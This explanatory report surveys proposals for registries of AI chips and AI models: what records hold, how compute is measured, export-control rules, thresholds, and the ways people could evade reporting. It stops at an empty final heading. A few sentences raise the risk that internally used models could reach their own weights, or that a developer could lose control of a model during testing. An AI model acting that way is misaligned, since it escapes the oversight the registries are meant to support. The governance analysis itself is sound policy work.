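# Registries of AI chips and AI models: how they would work and what they can verify

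## What chip registries and model registries are

A chip registry records advanced AI chips, individually or by quantity, along with their holders, locations and transfers. A model registry is a record, kept by or for a government, of AI models that meet a stated criterion. AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, usually with thousands of chips at a time in a data centre. Training produces a model, which is a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, while a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

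Governments already keep registries of many products and substances. Under the EU's REACH regulation, for instance, chemical suppliers must register each substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal for national registries of AI models on schemes like these.

### What goes into each record

Proposals for chip registries differ mainly over who has to report. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors search the ledger for diversion, meaning chips that ended up with someone other than the declared buyer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead describes a registry in which owners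 and data centre operators must tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are. A regulator with both kinds of report could compare transfers with holdings and identify chips that a reseller reported selling but no buyer reported receiving.

The proposals also differ in how long an entry lasts and how much it records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would open the entry at the factory and record the chip's declared purpose as well as its owner and location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would keep the entry open until the chip is destroyed, and compares this to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check that the material in a plant matches what has entered and left. A coarser option is to register data centres rather than individual chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests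 a possible cut-off of one megawatt of power use, roughly what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, and estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of data centres of that size. The list could include sites that hold no AI chips today but could hold them later.

For models, McKernon and colleagues propose a more detailed entry. The developer would report its identity, the number of parameters, the computation used in training, the amount and origin of the training data, a rough description of the architecture, the security measures around the model, the results of any safety tests, and whether anyone can download the weights. It would also describe the hardware in general terms. The hardware field is the natural place to link a model's entry to entries in a chip registry, but the link would need more than a general description.

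Developer registration is a lighter duty that falls on the company. It most resembles ordinary corporate registration, in which a company names an agent to accept legal papers so that people who want to sue it know where to send them. New York's new law on frontier AI requires this kind of registration. A regulator with a register of developers knows whom to contact but may know nothing about any particular model.

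### What a registry is not

A licence is permission that an authority can refuse, while registration is a duty to supply information. McKernon and colleagues deliberately separate the two by proposing a registry with no licensing requirement and no mandatory safety standard. The distinction is less clear in practice, because they would also fine developers who fail to register and require businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered. An unregistered model would then have few lawful business customers, which makes registration a condition of entering the market. It is still not a licence, because the developer only has to file a true and complete form, not persuade an official that the model is safe.

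Incident reporting is also separate from a registry. The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device companies to register their establishments and list their devices, and it collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a different database. The two systems work best together, because a report of harm is hard to act on without knowing which product caused it.

Software teams also use "model registry" to mean a private database of their own trained models, which helps them compare training runs and track versions. The research group Convergence Analysis flagged the ambiguity in its 2024 review of AI regulation. No government has a role in these databases, but a developer that keeps a good one already has much of the information a public registry would need.

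### The life of a chip

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a disc of silicon. A packager takes the separate pieces cut from the disc, joins one or more of them to memory, and tests the result. A server maker mounts the finished chips in servers, which resellers may trade several times before a data centre operator installs them. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development takes place on rented chips that the developer reaches over a network, so the user may never own a chip.

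The parties to each handover can record it, but they know different facts. The foundry knows how much it made and for whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, relied on this knowledge in its 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule required foundries to report quarterly on the advanced chips they made for designers that the government had not yet individually approved. The reports had to include each designer's contact details, a vetting form, product names and quantities sold. The bureau chose foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they work with many more designers and packagers.

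A foundry does not always know what its silicon will become. Earlier guidance treated attached memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign that a chip might need an export licence. The bureau described how a customer could order silicon just under that count and have an outside packager build it into a product above the legal performance limit. The packager is therefore the first party to handle a finished chip, with its performance settled, so packaging is a sensible time to create a registry entry for each chip.

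Later records depend on more people. Once chips are installed in servers, buyers and sellers trade whole servers, so a registry of individual chips needs a list of which chips are in which server. A repair can make that list wrong. Resale can involve companies that have no dealings with the manufacturer. When a data centre rents out its chips, the user changes but the owner and location stay the same, so a registry of owners would not record the change.

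### The life of a model

Sastry and colleagues divide a model's life into development and deployment. In development, engineers first choose a design and a dataset. They then train the model by running the data through it and adjusting its weights to improve its predictions. This stage takes the most computation. Afterwards they enhance the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or by training it on people's ratings of its answers. In deployment, many copies of the model run at once.

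A government can ask for a record at any of these points. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training that was under way or planned if it would exceed a set amount of computation. They later had to report where the weights were and the results of safety tests. McKernon and colleagues would set the deadline just before public deployment. China's rules for recommendation algorithms, as Convergence Analysis summarises them, allow ten days after publication.

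A registration deadline tied to public release leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Sastry and colleagues argue that some risks could be worse with these models, since they may have easier access to private code and even to their own weights. A deadline before training covers them, but the developer can then provide only a plan, because there are no test results yet.

### Measuring the computation

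Many rules pick out models by the amount of computation that went into training them. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication or an addition. For large language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4.

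Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That puts it above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below New York's threshold of 10^26. But the estimate is easy to misuse. Tokens count each time the model trains on them, so 5 trillion tokens used three times count as 15 trillion. Some models also send each token through only part of the network. If the same 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters for each token, the correct estimate would be 3.6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. An official could not work this out from a registry that recorded only the model's total size.

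US export rules measure the chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance, or TPP, as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

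TPP is now also used to measure whole data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China and certain other countries. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, or about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

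These figures assume peak speed, which the rule takes from the highest figure in the manufacturer's published material. Real work runs slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 104 days to train the model in the example, and 750 would need almost four years. Over a full year, the 10,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, which is above New York's threshold, but about 9.5 × 10^25 at 30 per cent, which is below it. Their entry in a chip registry would be the same in both cases. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the number of operations and leave the TPP unchanged. A count of chips therefore sets an upper limit on what their holder could have trained, but doesn't show how much of that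 capacity the holder used.

### Declared and verified information

A registry can hold both declared information, which the registrant has stated but nobody has yet checked, and verified information, which someone other than the registrant has checked by inspection, measurement or cryptographic proof. For example, laboratories in the United States that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and describe their security measures. Inspectors then confirm what the laboratories disclosed, and the authorities run background checks on key staff.

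Chips are harder to check because a rule may depend on a quantity that nobody outside the design company can easily verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2025 that designers might misstate how fast their chips were. Contracts could bar a foundry from studying the design file, and performance can be difficult to judge even with the file. The bureau therefore relied on two cruder facts, the generation of manufacturing process and the number of transistors. A foundry can verify the first immediately because it runs the process, and the foundry and the packager can establish the second between them. Both facts are much harder to lie about than speed, though neither measures it directly. When a foundry reports them to the government, however, they become the foundry's own declaration, and the government has to decide whether to check it.

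### Four tests for a registry

Whether a registry is any use to a regulator depends on four things.

| Test | For a chip registry | For a model registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it complete? | Does every chip that the rule covers have an entry? | Does every model that meets the criterion have an entry? |
| Is it true? | Is the chip really where the entry places it, with that holder? | Do the stated size, computation and test results match the real model? |
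| Is it current? | Has anyone moved, sold or scrapped the chip since? | Has the developer retrained or replaced the model since? |
| Is it about the thing the rule cares about? | Does the entry cover the use or the user that the rule is meant to control? | Does the entry bear on the danger that the rule is meant to control? |

Checking that a registry's entries are true requires different evidence from checking that none are missing. An inspector who doubts an entry can visit the address it lists, but one who suspects that an entry is missing has no address to visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws the same distinction for computing work. It separates checking that a declared job is what the operator says it is from checking that there are no large undeclared jobs. It then divides the second task by whether an undeclared job might run in a data centre that inspectors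 know about or in one they don't.

Records need more frequent updates when the things they describe change quickly. McKernon and colleagues propose that model developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Chips can cross several borders in a week, so the proposals for chips tie updates to each sale, although this still misses chips that move without being sold.

A record can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. For example, an entry might state that a data centre company holds 10,000 H100s at a certain address, and inspectors might have counted them that morning. That is enough to enforce a limit on how many chips one company may own. But to enforce a ban on a particular foreign developer training large models, the regulator would need to know who was renting the chips and what they were being used for, which the entry doesn't include.

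## The case for registering AI chips

Supporters of a chip registry argue that chips offer a way to control AI because they are the one ingredient of AI that can be counted. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, quoted by Sastry and colleagues, wrote in 2023 that nuclear weapons were physical objects that rivals could count, whereas AI is digital and hard to observe. Supporters largely agree about models and the data and algorithms behind them. *OHGOOD*, a LessWrong forum essay about the procedures of a chip registry, points out that anyone can download Common Crawl, a collection of 250 billion web pages, and that scientific journals publish the key algorithms.

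The argument is that governments could identify everyone able to train a powerful model by tracking AI chips. Training the most capable general-purpose models takes thousands of these chips running for weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) put the number of plants able to produce the necessary circuits at fewer than two dozen worldwide. Governments that monitored those plants would know how many chips exist, and could then follow each chip to its holder. The resulting list would be most useful for ruling people out, because anyone without enough chips can't be training a powerful model.

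Shavit concedes that two of these steps are open to doubt. Large training runs may not remain the only route to dangerous models. And companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, some of which governments may never find. A registry could therefore miss a training run small enough to be done entirely on unregistered chips.

Supporters worry less about secret production. Sastry and colleagues think "ghost chips", made outside the registry, are unlikely because a factory near the state of the art is so hard to build. An existing foundry could under-report its output, but inspectors could put instruments on its machines or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

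### The main proposals

Shavit proposed a chip-owner directory as one part of a system for checking that companies and governments obey agreed rules on training AI models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a developer's chips for traces of forbidden training. A developer could evade this check by leaving chips out of the directory, so the directory has to be complete. An international consortium would therefore monitor chip production, for example with continuous video of key machines. Each company that handled the chips afterwards would be responsible for any that went missing before the next company took over. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's permanent ID to that owner.

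The American proposals are mostly about export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot reliably tell where exported AI chips are supposed to be. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) recommends that the bureau keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample. Exporters would supply the data under a licence that the bureau would normally grant. The registry itself would be a small part of the cost. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full programme about $11 million a year, of which $9.9 million would pay for staff. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, would have the same bureau run the registry but record chips from manufacture. It presents the registry partly as groundwork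 for later rules, such as a limit on how much computing power one organisation may have.

CNAS returned to the subject in 2025, after concluding that smuggling was probably already undermining US controls. This time it called for a requirement to notify BIS about chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). It also suggested that chip companies voluntarily take steps such as auditing their distributors' sales data and forbidding customers to resell chips.

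Other proposals would use a registry to stop training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls its overall plan a "Compute Pause Button". Chipmakers and foundries would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body, which would look for signs that chips were reaching undeclared buyers. A second database would track each finished chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips while officials tracked new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.

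These plans all involve a list of chips, but they differ in how accurate the list must be. CNAS designed its inspections to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips or more, so a registry that had lost track of 1,000 would still be accurate enough. Under the treaty, however, 1,000 missing chips could supply more than 50 forbidden clusters.

The 2026 proposals differ on how complete a registry can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a registry that follows chips from factory to destruction as feasible in the near term. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify stockpiles at home and abroad before hardware spreads too widely to track. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that following every chip through its full paper trail isn't feasible, because there are too many intermediaries in too many countries. It proposes that auditors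 pick a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through contracts, shipping manifests and the receiving data centre's records, which companies should already have. This method keeps no running total, so auditors could learn that a chip in their sample had gone missing without knowing how many others had.

### Who reports

Chipmakers are the easiest to regulate. Convergence Analysis calculated that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government would need to deal with only two or three vendors. However, a vendor often knows only its direct customers, not who gets the chips after them. Most other chip designers keep their chips and rent out access to them, so a registry that relied on sales reports would miss those chips. Reports from the foundries would cover them.

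Resellers know where the chips went next, but there are many of them, and some have reasons to keep quiet. Owners know the most about where their chips are and have the most to gain from lying. Shavit thinks owners are manageable because most are data centre operators, who already have to keep track of expensive equipment.

*OHGOOD* proposes a sensible rule that both the buyer and the seller confirm the details of a sale, usually within seven days. Without the buyer's confirmation, a seller could keep a chip and report that someone else had bought it. A buyer can prove possession by having the chip produce a cryptographic signature, but a seller has no comparable way to prove that a chip is gone. The essay would also require companies to name their real owners, since a person who controlled both companies could confirm a false sale for both sides.

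### Chips, servers or clusters

Recording individual chips gives inspectors specific items to look for and lets the registry's operator compare the total number of entries with the number of chips the foundries made. However, the database would have millions of entries, and someone would have to correct it whenever a technician swapped a chip. Recording servers would match how companies trade the hardware, but someone can remove some of a server's chips without changing its serial number.

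A third possibility is to record only clusters, groups of chips that work together as one system. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for a registry of large concentrations of advanced chips in the United States. Executive Order 14110 had already required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. A list like this is short and focuses on who could train a large model. But it leaves out chips in warehouses and clusters just below the cut-off. The registry's keeper wouldn't notice that they were missing, because there would be no production total to compare the list against.

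A registry could collect both kinds of report, with makers reporting chips and owners reporting clusters. A large gap between the two totals would give the registry's keeper reason to investigate.

### Which chips to leave out

Some AI-capable chips are also good for video games, so every proposal needs a lower limit on the purchases it covers. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, and Shavit would exempt individuals, in both cases only while such buyers remain a small part of the market. *OHGOOD* also proposes considering the type of chip and the buyer. For example, someone who pays in an unusual way and has just bought many server motherboards is probably not buying the chips for gaming.

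At 40 per cent utilisation, eight H100s would need more than 350 years to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, so a single purchase of eight chips poses little risk. But a buyer could acquire 10,000 chips by splitting the order into 1,250 such purchases. US rules on cash payments address this kind of splitting by counting related transactions together, which works as long as the seller can tell that they are related.

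The 16-chip limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues does more to prevent banned training than to prevent training without the required approval. Sixteen H100s at the same utilisation would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22, the level at which it requires approval and monitoring. Someone could therefore legally own an unmonitored group of chips and use it for training that is illegal without approval.

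*The Closing Window* proposes restricting direct chip purchases by small buyers and steering them towards renting chips over a network, so that there would be fewer owners to track. This would also leave small companies dependent on the big cloud providers.

*OHGOOD* would eventually drop old chips from the registry as they become obsolete for advanced work, and Shavit expects their importance to fade. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. An old chip may be useless for training the best current models but still help train one that would have alarmed regulators a few years earlier.

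### National or international

A national registry could start soonest. Convergence Analysis concluded that the US president could order one without new legislation, although Congress would probably have to fund it. Tracking resale abroad would be harder, because the United States has precedents for making American companies report transfers but none for transfers between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis suggested expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers. The group expected US allies to object to this as surveillance and overreach.

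An international keeper would suit a treaty better, since China is unlikely to trust a list that only the US government can edit. *OHGOOD* proposes an international non-profit. It also describes the arrangement for nuclear material, in which each country keeps its own registry and shares the data with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. This compromise seems the most plausible for chips, because governments could build national registries first and connect them later. They would need to agree early on a common format for chip IDs. Otherwise, a chip that crossed a border could appear in both countries' registries or in neither.

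### Resale, failure and scrapping

The CNAS plan requires owners to report when they resell, lose or destroy a chip. Shavit and *OHGOOD* both propose investigating when large numbers of chips disappear at once. *OHGOOD* expects few such cases, on the grounds that people look after valuable equipment and sell it when they upgrade.

CNAS's figures on hardware failure make this look optimistic. It estimated that about 5 per cent of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, fail each year in heavy use, and that about 1 million export-controlled chips were abroad in 2023. At that rate, some 50,000 would fail every year, five times the number that CNAS counts as large-scale smuggling. The estimate is rough, and technicians can repair some failed chips, but a dishonest owner could still report working chips as dead and sell them a few at a time without standing out. A registry could guard against this by keeping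 a chip's entry open until someone has handed in the dead chip or a recycler has confirmed its ID.

*OHGOOD* also proposes a financial incentive. A chip's maker would pay a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's price, and whoever owned the chip over the next five years would collect the money in instalments. If an instalment went unclaimed, the keeper would know that the chip might be missing. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, which is enough to make honest owners keep their records up to date but won't stop a smuggler who can sell the chip for several thousand dollars above the normal price.

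### A sample record

The record below describes a fictional chip. It combines fields from Shavit, CNAS, *OHGOOD* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* with the server details that a registry of individual chips would need.

| Field | Sample entry | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip ID | A unique number in the hardware, with a code for checking the chip's signature | Designer |
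| Type and speed | H100, about 16,000 TPP | Designer |
| Origin | Foundry and packager; packaged 14 May 2024 | Foundry and packager |
| Server | Server serial number; position 3 of 8 | Server maker, then the owner after any repair |
| Transfers | To server maker, 2 June 2024; to reseller, 20 June; to Northmere Cloud, 9 July | Seller and buyer, each time |
| Owner | Northmere Cloud, with the name of its controlling shareholder | Owner |
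| Site | Street address of the data centre | Owner |
| Renter | Alder Labs, from 1 February 2026; no end date yet | Owner |
| Declared purpose | Training language models | Owner or renter |
| Status | In service | Owner |
| Last inspection | 11 March 2026: ID matched, no sign of tampering | Inspector |

Only the last row is strictly verified, and it describes the chip on a single day. The transfers are somewhat more reliable than a single company's declaration because two companies had to give the same account. The declared purpose is the weakest entry, because checking it would require evidence of what the chip computed, such as a detailed record of the training run.

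Records of who is renting each chip would take the most work to maintain, because cloud companies rent chips by the hour. *OHGOOD* therefore proposes that these companies report rentals automatically and keep only minimal details on low-risk customers.

Everything else in the record depends on the ID. Manufacturers already put serial numbers on most AI chips, but a thief can copy a number onto a different chip. *OHGOOD* therefore proposes adding a small security component that holds a secret key. A stand-alone version costs less than a dollar, but the component would have to be part of the AI chip's own silicon so that nobody could move it to another chip. Sastry and colleagues also mention physically unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny variations from manufacturing. They consider adding an ID cheaply without harming the chip an unsolved problem.

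### The precedents

Supporters most often compare chip registration to nuclear material accounting. Shavit makes the comparison because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Chips are easier to track in one respect, since each is a single object with its own number. Uranium often comes as powder or gas, so a plant's accounts never balance exactly.

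In other respects, chips are harder to control than nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favours the comparison, acknowledges that companies make millions of chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry and have a huge range of civilian uses. Enrichment also leaves physical traces that inspectors can measure, while a chip looks the same before and after a forbidden training run unless its activity was logged. A bomb has to be stored somewhere, but Shavit points out that anyone holding an illegally trained model could copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. A chip registry therefore has to help catch violations before training ends, because there may be nothing to confiscate afterwards.

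US trade law has more modest precedents. Exporters of certain high-performance computers already have to report to the government after shipment, and CNAS modelled its registry on that duty. Convergence Analysis points to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require American companies to report transfers of weapons and military technology. Both rules show that companies can manage this kind of paperwork, but they do little to track a chip once it has passed between two foreign resellers.

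Sastry and colleagues argue that governments already track many private transactions, citing the rule that American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000. But the tax authorities don't follow the banknotes after recording the payment, whereas a chip registry would have to keep track of chips after they are sold.

Existing registers of serial numbers, such as those for guns, are closest in form to a chip registry. Gun registers miss home-made "ghost guns", which have no serial number. This is less of a problem for chips because nobody can make an H100 at home. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also cites Indonesia's enforcement against smartphones that break its import rules. A phone has to connect to a mobile network, which can read its serial number and refuse service. An AI chip doesn't depend on an outside network, so its owner can run it in a private building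 for years without connecting it to the internet. The paper suggests that governments could restrict violators' access to firmware updates (the manufacturer's revisions to a chip's built-in software), cloud services, and even electricity or the internet. Chips that already work can run without updates. They do need power, but the authorities could cut it only if they knew which building the chips were in.

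## The case for registering AI models

The case for registering AI models begins with how little governments know about them. Officials can't count models as they can chips. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made this case in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They wrote that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors had built.

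Governments don't accept this in other industries. In the United States, securities brokers and companies that handle civilian nuclear material have to register. The three authors thought that AI regulation should begin the same way, because registration mostly asks for facts that a developer already has. They also expected it to expose bad actors. They reasoned that most people who registered would mean no harm, so anyone who avoided registering would deserve a closer look, but this only helps if somebody notices the unregistered model.

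*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains why ordinary product rules aren't enough for AI. Hadfield borrows the term "legibility" from James Scott, who used it to describe how early states mapped land and imposed surnames so that they could collect taxes. Older AI systems were legible. A bank's credit-scoring software, for example, had a known owner and one purpose. Large language models are less legible because they have many uses and even their developers can't fully explain how they work. Regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, but AI companies keep their most advanced models on their own servers and treat their methods as trade secrets.

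Hadfield adds that a government can require registration without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Leading scientists disagree about the danger, and she thinks officials need the registry's information to judge who is right.

### What officials would do with it

Hadfield also co-wrote the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The three documents are therefore versions of one idea, and their agreement shouldn't count as independent support.

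According to the 2024 version, a registry would let officials follow what the leading models can do, identify the models that a rule applies to, write narrower rules, and build technical expertise by running the registry. Identifying models is the most concrete of these four purposes, since a safety rule for models above a certain size is hard to enforce without a list of those models.

McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they say it could later support rules such as licensing, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off-switches. They want such rules only if the evidence calls for them, but a developer deciding whether to support the registry would reasonably count them as a drawback.

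### Which models qualify

The 2023 proposal put the threshold near or slightly above GPT-4. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size, so a government wanting to express the threshold in parameters or computation would have had to ask the company for the figures.

McKernon and colleagues offer numbers instead. As an example, they suggest that a developer should register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

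- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 (100 trillion) training tokens;
- at least 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters, meaning the parameters that the model uses for each token;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field or someone has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier. The fields include nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

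These figures are meant to exclude every model released before January 2024. The separate conditions matter for models with an unusual ratio of training data to parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would have to register because of its data alone.

The last condition would be the hardest to apply. A fairly small company could train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, which would reach 10^23 FLOP. Whether the developer has to register the model may then depend on a test result, but the proposal doesn't require any tests. A developer that never checked whether its model helped with cyberattacks might not know it had to register.

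Fixed thresholds also become outdated. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from September 2024 with about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP two years later, and wouldn't have to register the result. McKernon and colleagues therefore expect governments to keep revising the thresholds.

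Hadfield offers a partial defence in her 2026 paper. She says the threshold should be set where the government's knowledge ends, whether or not danger begins there. A cheaper equivalent of a familiar model may then not need an entry, because officials already know roughly what it can do. But they wouldn't know who had built it, and identifying the people responsible was one of the original reasons for a registry.

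### Before training, before release or after

Several industries have to register products long before selling them. Drug makers register new drugs with the US authorities before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register before manufacturing begins. McKernon and colleagues considered a similarly early deadline for AI but chose one just before release. An early entry would lack test results and the computation used in fine-tuning, and the developer may never release many of its experimental models.

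They concede that a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals its weights or the developer loses control of it during testing. In the long term, they want governments to see models during development. Hadfield's later paper also ties registration to deployment but sets no filing deadline.

A deadline after release would be easiest for developers, but until then customers might have no registration to check. Filing in two stages looks like a better compromise. The developer could give brief notice when a large training run begins, stating the site and the planned computation, and complete the entry before release. In September 2024, the US government proposed a more demanding schedule of quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers while revealing little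 more about safety.

### Who can see the entry

The draft EU AI Act of 2023 would have put details of large models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to disclose these details only to the government, under a duty of confidentiality. For the United States, they suggested a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Developers would describe their models and training data without handing over either.

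McKernon and colleagues would let the public look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model. They worry that competitors could copy technical details and that criminals could learn from test results how to misuse a model. They also expect a confidential registry to be quicker to set up, with fewer legal complications and less opposition from AI companies.

Secrecy makes false figures harder to catch, though. A former employee or a rival might spot one in a public entry, but only officials could catch one in a confidential entry, so the officials' own expertise is important. McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry with little outsourcing, and point to the trouble that followed when US aviation regulators let Boeing certify parts of its own work.

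### A bare list or a condition of sale

McKernon and colleagues would fine developers who don't register their models. They would base the fines on annual turnover, since a fixed sum could ruin a university team and mean nothing to a large company. But their proposal relies more on requiring business customers to check that a model is registered. Customers who fail to check would also be fined, much as the US government fines employers who knowingly hire people who aren't authorised to work. Registered models would carry an identifier and a digital certificate, like the certificates that web browsers use to check websites.

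A customer who found no entry for a model could not tell whether it was illegally unregistered or too small to need registration, because the facts that would settle the question are confidential. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give large customers contractual guarantees, so customers would often be relying on the developer's word.

Hadfield goes further in her 2026 paper, describing registration as an "off-switch". In the 2023 proposal, de-registration was a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Hadfield now suggests that officials could also suspend a model's registration after discovering a serious enough risk, for instance when one developer reports a dangerous capability that others haven't tested for. Customers would then have to stop using the model. This is a bigger change than her emphasis on disclosure suggests, because a developer that had filed an honest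 and complete form could still lose its market if officials judged its model too dangerous. Officials would then have much of the power of a licensing authority.

The off-switch would need new technology, because a customer's software might have to check the registration every time it sent the model a request. It would also work poorly for models that people can download. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a downloaded model it uses only internally. She says such models are currently much smaller than GPT-4, but this is a weak reason to postpone the question. McKernon and colleagues' token count implies that training Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold.

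Hadfield would apply the same off-switch to AI agents, systems that carry out general instructions by taking actions such as sending emails or signing contracts. Anyone harmed by an agent could use its registration to find out whom to sue. Other scholars have since taken up the idea. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Werbach proposes several tiers of registration and would reward deployers who provide more information with legal protections.

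Cuéllar later took part in a more sceptical study, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether governments could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Licensing could take years to set up and could burden small developers most, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's brief on the study, and many such concerns also apply to registration. A registry that only lists models avoids some of these concerns, but the more power a registry has to block sales, the more it will need the staff and clear criteria of a licensing system.

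American politics also favours a registry that only lists models, at least for now. The Hoover Institution reports that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators, and explicitly ruled out its use as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. A federal registry with the power to shut models down would probably need an act of Congress.

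### One entry per model, version or family

Developers change their models constantly. GPT-3 was originally eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and at least fifty models now go by that name. Requiring a full entry for each would create too much paperwork for the registry, but a single entry for all of them would contain little information about any particular model.

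McKernon and colleagues propose grouping versions of a model into families, as US drug regulators do with medicines that differ only in dose. The family's entry would list the highest figure reached by any version on each measure, such as size or training compute. A new version would need a complete submission if it exceeded any of these figures by 20 per cent. Otherwise, the developer would usually report only the version's name. Any model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family, because better algorithms could make it far more capable at the same size.

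Under the 20 per cent rule, a developer could double a model's size without a complete submission by making four successive increases of 19 per cent, if each new version becomes the baseline for the next. Measuring each increase from the last complete submission would prevent this.

Developers would also be tempted to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would hold every model in a family to the rules for its most capable member. Models in a family would also need the same security and degree of openness. Verifying that customers are using the registered version of a model is a separate problem.

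### The burden and the risks

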